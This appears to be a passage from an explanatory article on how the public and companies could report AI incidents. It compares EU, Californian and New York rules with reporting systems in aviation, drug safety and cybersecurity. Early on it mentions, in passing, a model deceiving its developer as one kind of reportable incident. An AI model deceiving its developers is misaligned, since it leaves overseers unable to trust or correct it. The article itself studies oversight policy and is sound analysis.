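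Hardly any ordinary users will have such an incident to report. Dangerous medical advice wouldn't normally qualify, nor would the 200 deleted photographs or GPT-4o's flattery. People outside the company are also unlikely to know whether a model has deceived its developer. The law protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't stop a company from banning a customer. The office doesn't have to start publishing its annual anonymised summaries until January 2027, so there is no official count yet of reports from the public.

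The European Union's AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority if they have grounds to think somebody has broken it. A bad answer from an AI system isn't necessarily a breach, so this right doesn't cover every problem a user might want to report. The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 may produce few reports for now, because the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

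Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models like those behind ChatGPT, agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, user reports are one way to discover these incidents. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. This is close to the safe harbour that researchers have asked for, but it is meant for outside evaluators, not every customer.

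New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. A developer could first learn of the incident from a user's complaint.

A public channel may also attract few reports because people don't think of telling the government. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a public authority. If AI users behave similarly, most reports of serious failures will reach the company first, and the government will learn of them only if the company passes them on.

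### Why a duty to report isn't enough

A legal duty to report can produce many reports. One analysis estimated that medical device manufacturers, who must report certain malfunctions, supplied 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's main database. Kesari (2023), whose work Wei and Heim describe, found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful.

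But companies look for ways around a vague duty. When American rules didn't make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. One denied that a problem concerned safety and later recalled cars because of it. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole.

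Companies can also avoid creating evidence of safety problems. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may keep fewer records of an incident if they fear the records will end up in court. An AI company with the same fear might investigate users' complaints less thoroughly, since it doesn't have to report what it doesn't discover. Independent reports from the public make this strategy riskier.

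Mandatory reporting also misses most incidents that people could learn from, because it usually applies only to severe harm. In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Nobody was hurt on the flight that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974, but knowing about it would have been very useful to other crews.

### Combining duties with voluntary reports

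*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends requiring AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting everyone else report less serious problems voluntarily. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that the state's governor convened, also favours combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. The developer knows most about how its model works, while users see what happens when people rely on it.

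Gailmard and colleagues want the mandatory part to start small, because a broad duty would overwhelm officials with trivial reports before they had learned to sort them. The legislature or a regulator could widen the duty later. They also suggest offering access to combined industry-wide data as a reward to companies that report, so that each learns from the others' failures.

They compared 11 existing reporting systems, some of which already work this way. The table shows five of them.

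| System | Who must report | Who may report | Protection for people who report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US drug reaction database (FAERS) | Manufacturers | Health workers and patients | Health workers are shielded from civil liability |
| ASRS | Nobody | Anyone who notices a danger in aviation | Confidentiality and a waiver of many penalties |
| US cyber incident reporting (CIRCIA) | Operators of critical infrastructure, once the rules are final | Anyone affected by an incident | Still being decided in 2025 |
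| CERT Coordination Center | Nobody | Anyone | None from liability |
| AI Incident Database | Nobody | Anyone | No formal protection |

In their comparison of industries, Wei and Heim find that reporting systems can help people learn from failures or help officials punish them, but seldom do both well. If the agency that fines developers also collects voluntary reports, people who are partly to blame will not report. They therefore suggest that a government with both aims may need two systems. Regulators usually run mandatory systems, while bodies without enforcement powers are better placed to win the trust of people who report voluntarily.

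California partly follows this advice. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but the attorney general brings cases against developers that break the law. The separation is weaker than in aviation, because the office may share what it receives with other parts of government, whereas NASA removes the names before sharing reports.

Two reporting systems can share one form, and a person who has just seen an AI agent do something alarming shouldn't have to work out which law covers it. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point for oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each report to the right agency. In cybersecurity, by contrast, there are at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, and some of the requirements duplicate each other.

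Combining several sources can also give nearly complete coverage. By one estimate, the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, a far higher share than in most of the drug-safety studies. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. But a bird strike is much easier to recognise than bad advice from a chatbot, so AI companies are unlikely to reach 91% just by opening more channels.

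Wei and Heim took their lessons from nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, drugs, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so their study is weaker evidence of how often such systems fail. They also doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines have. AI companies compete fiercely and guard technical details, and their workers have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. If developers won't join a voluntary system, the law may have to require them to report, while confidentiality and safe harbour would do more to encourage reports from their users and outside testers.
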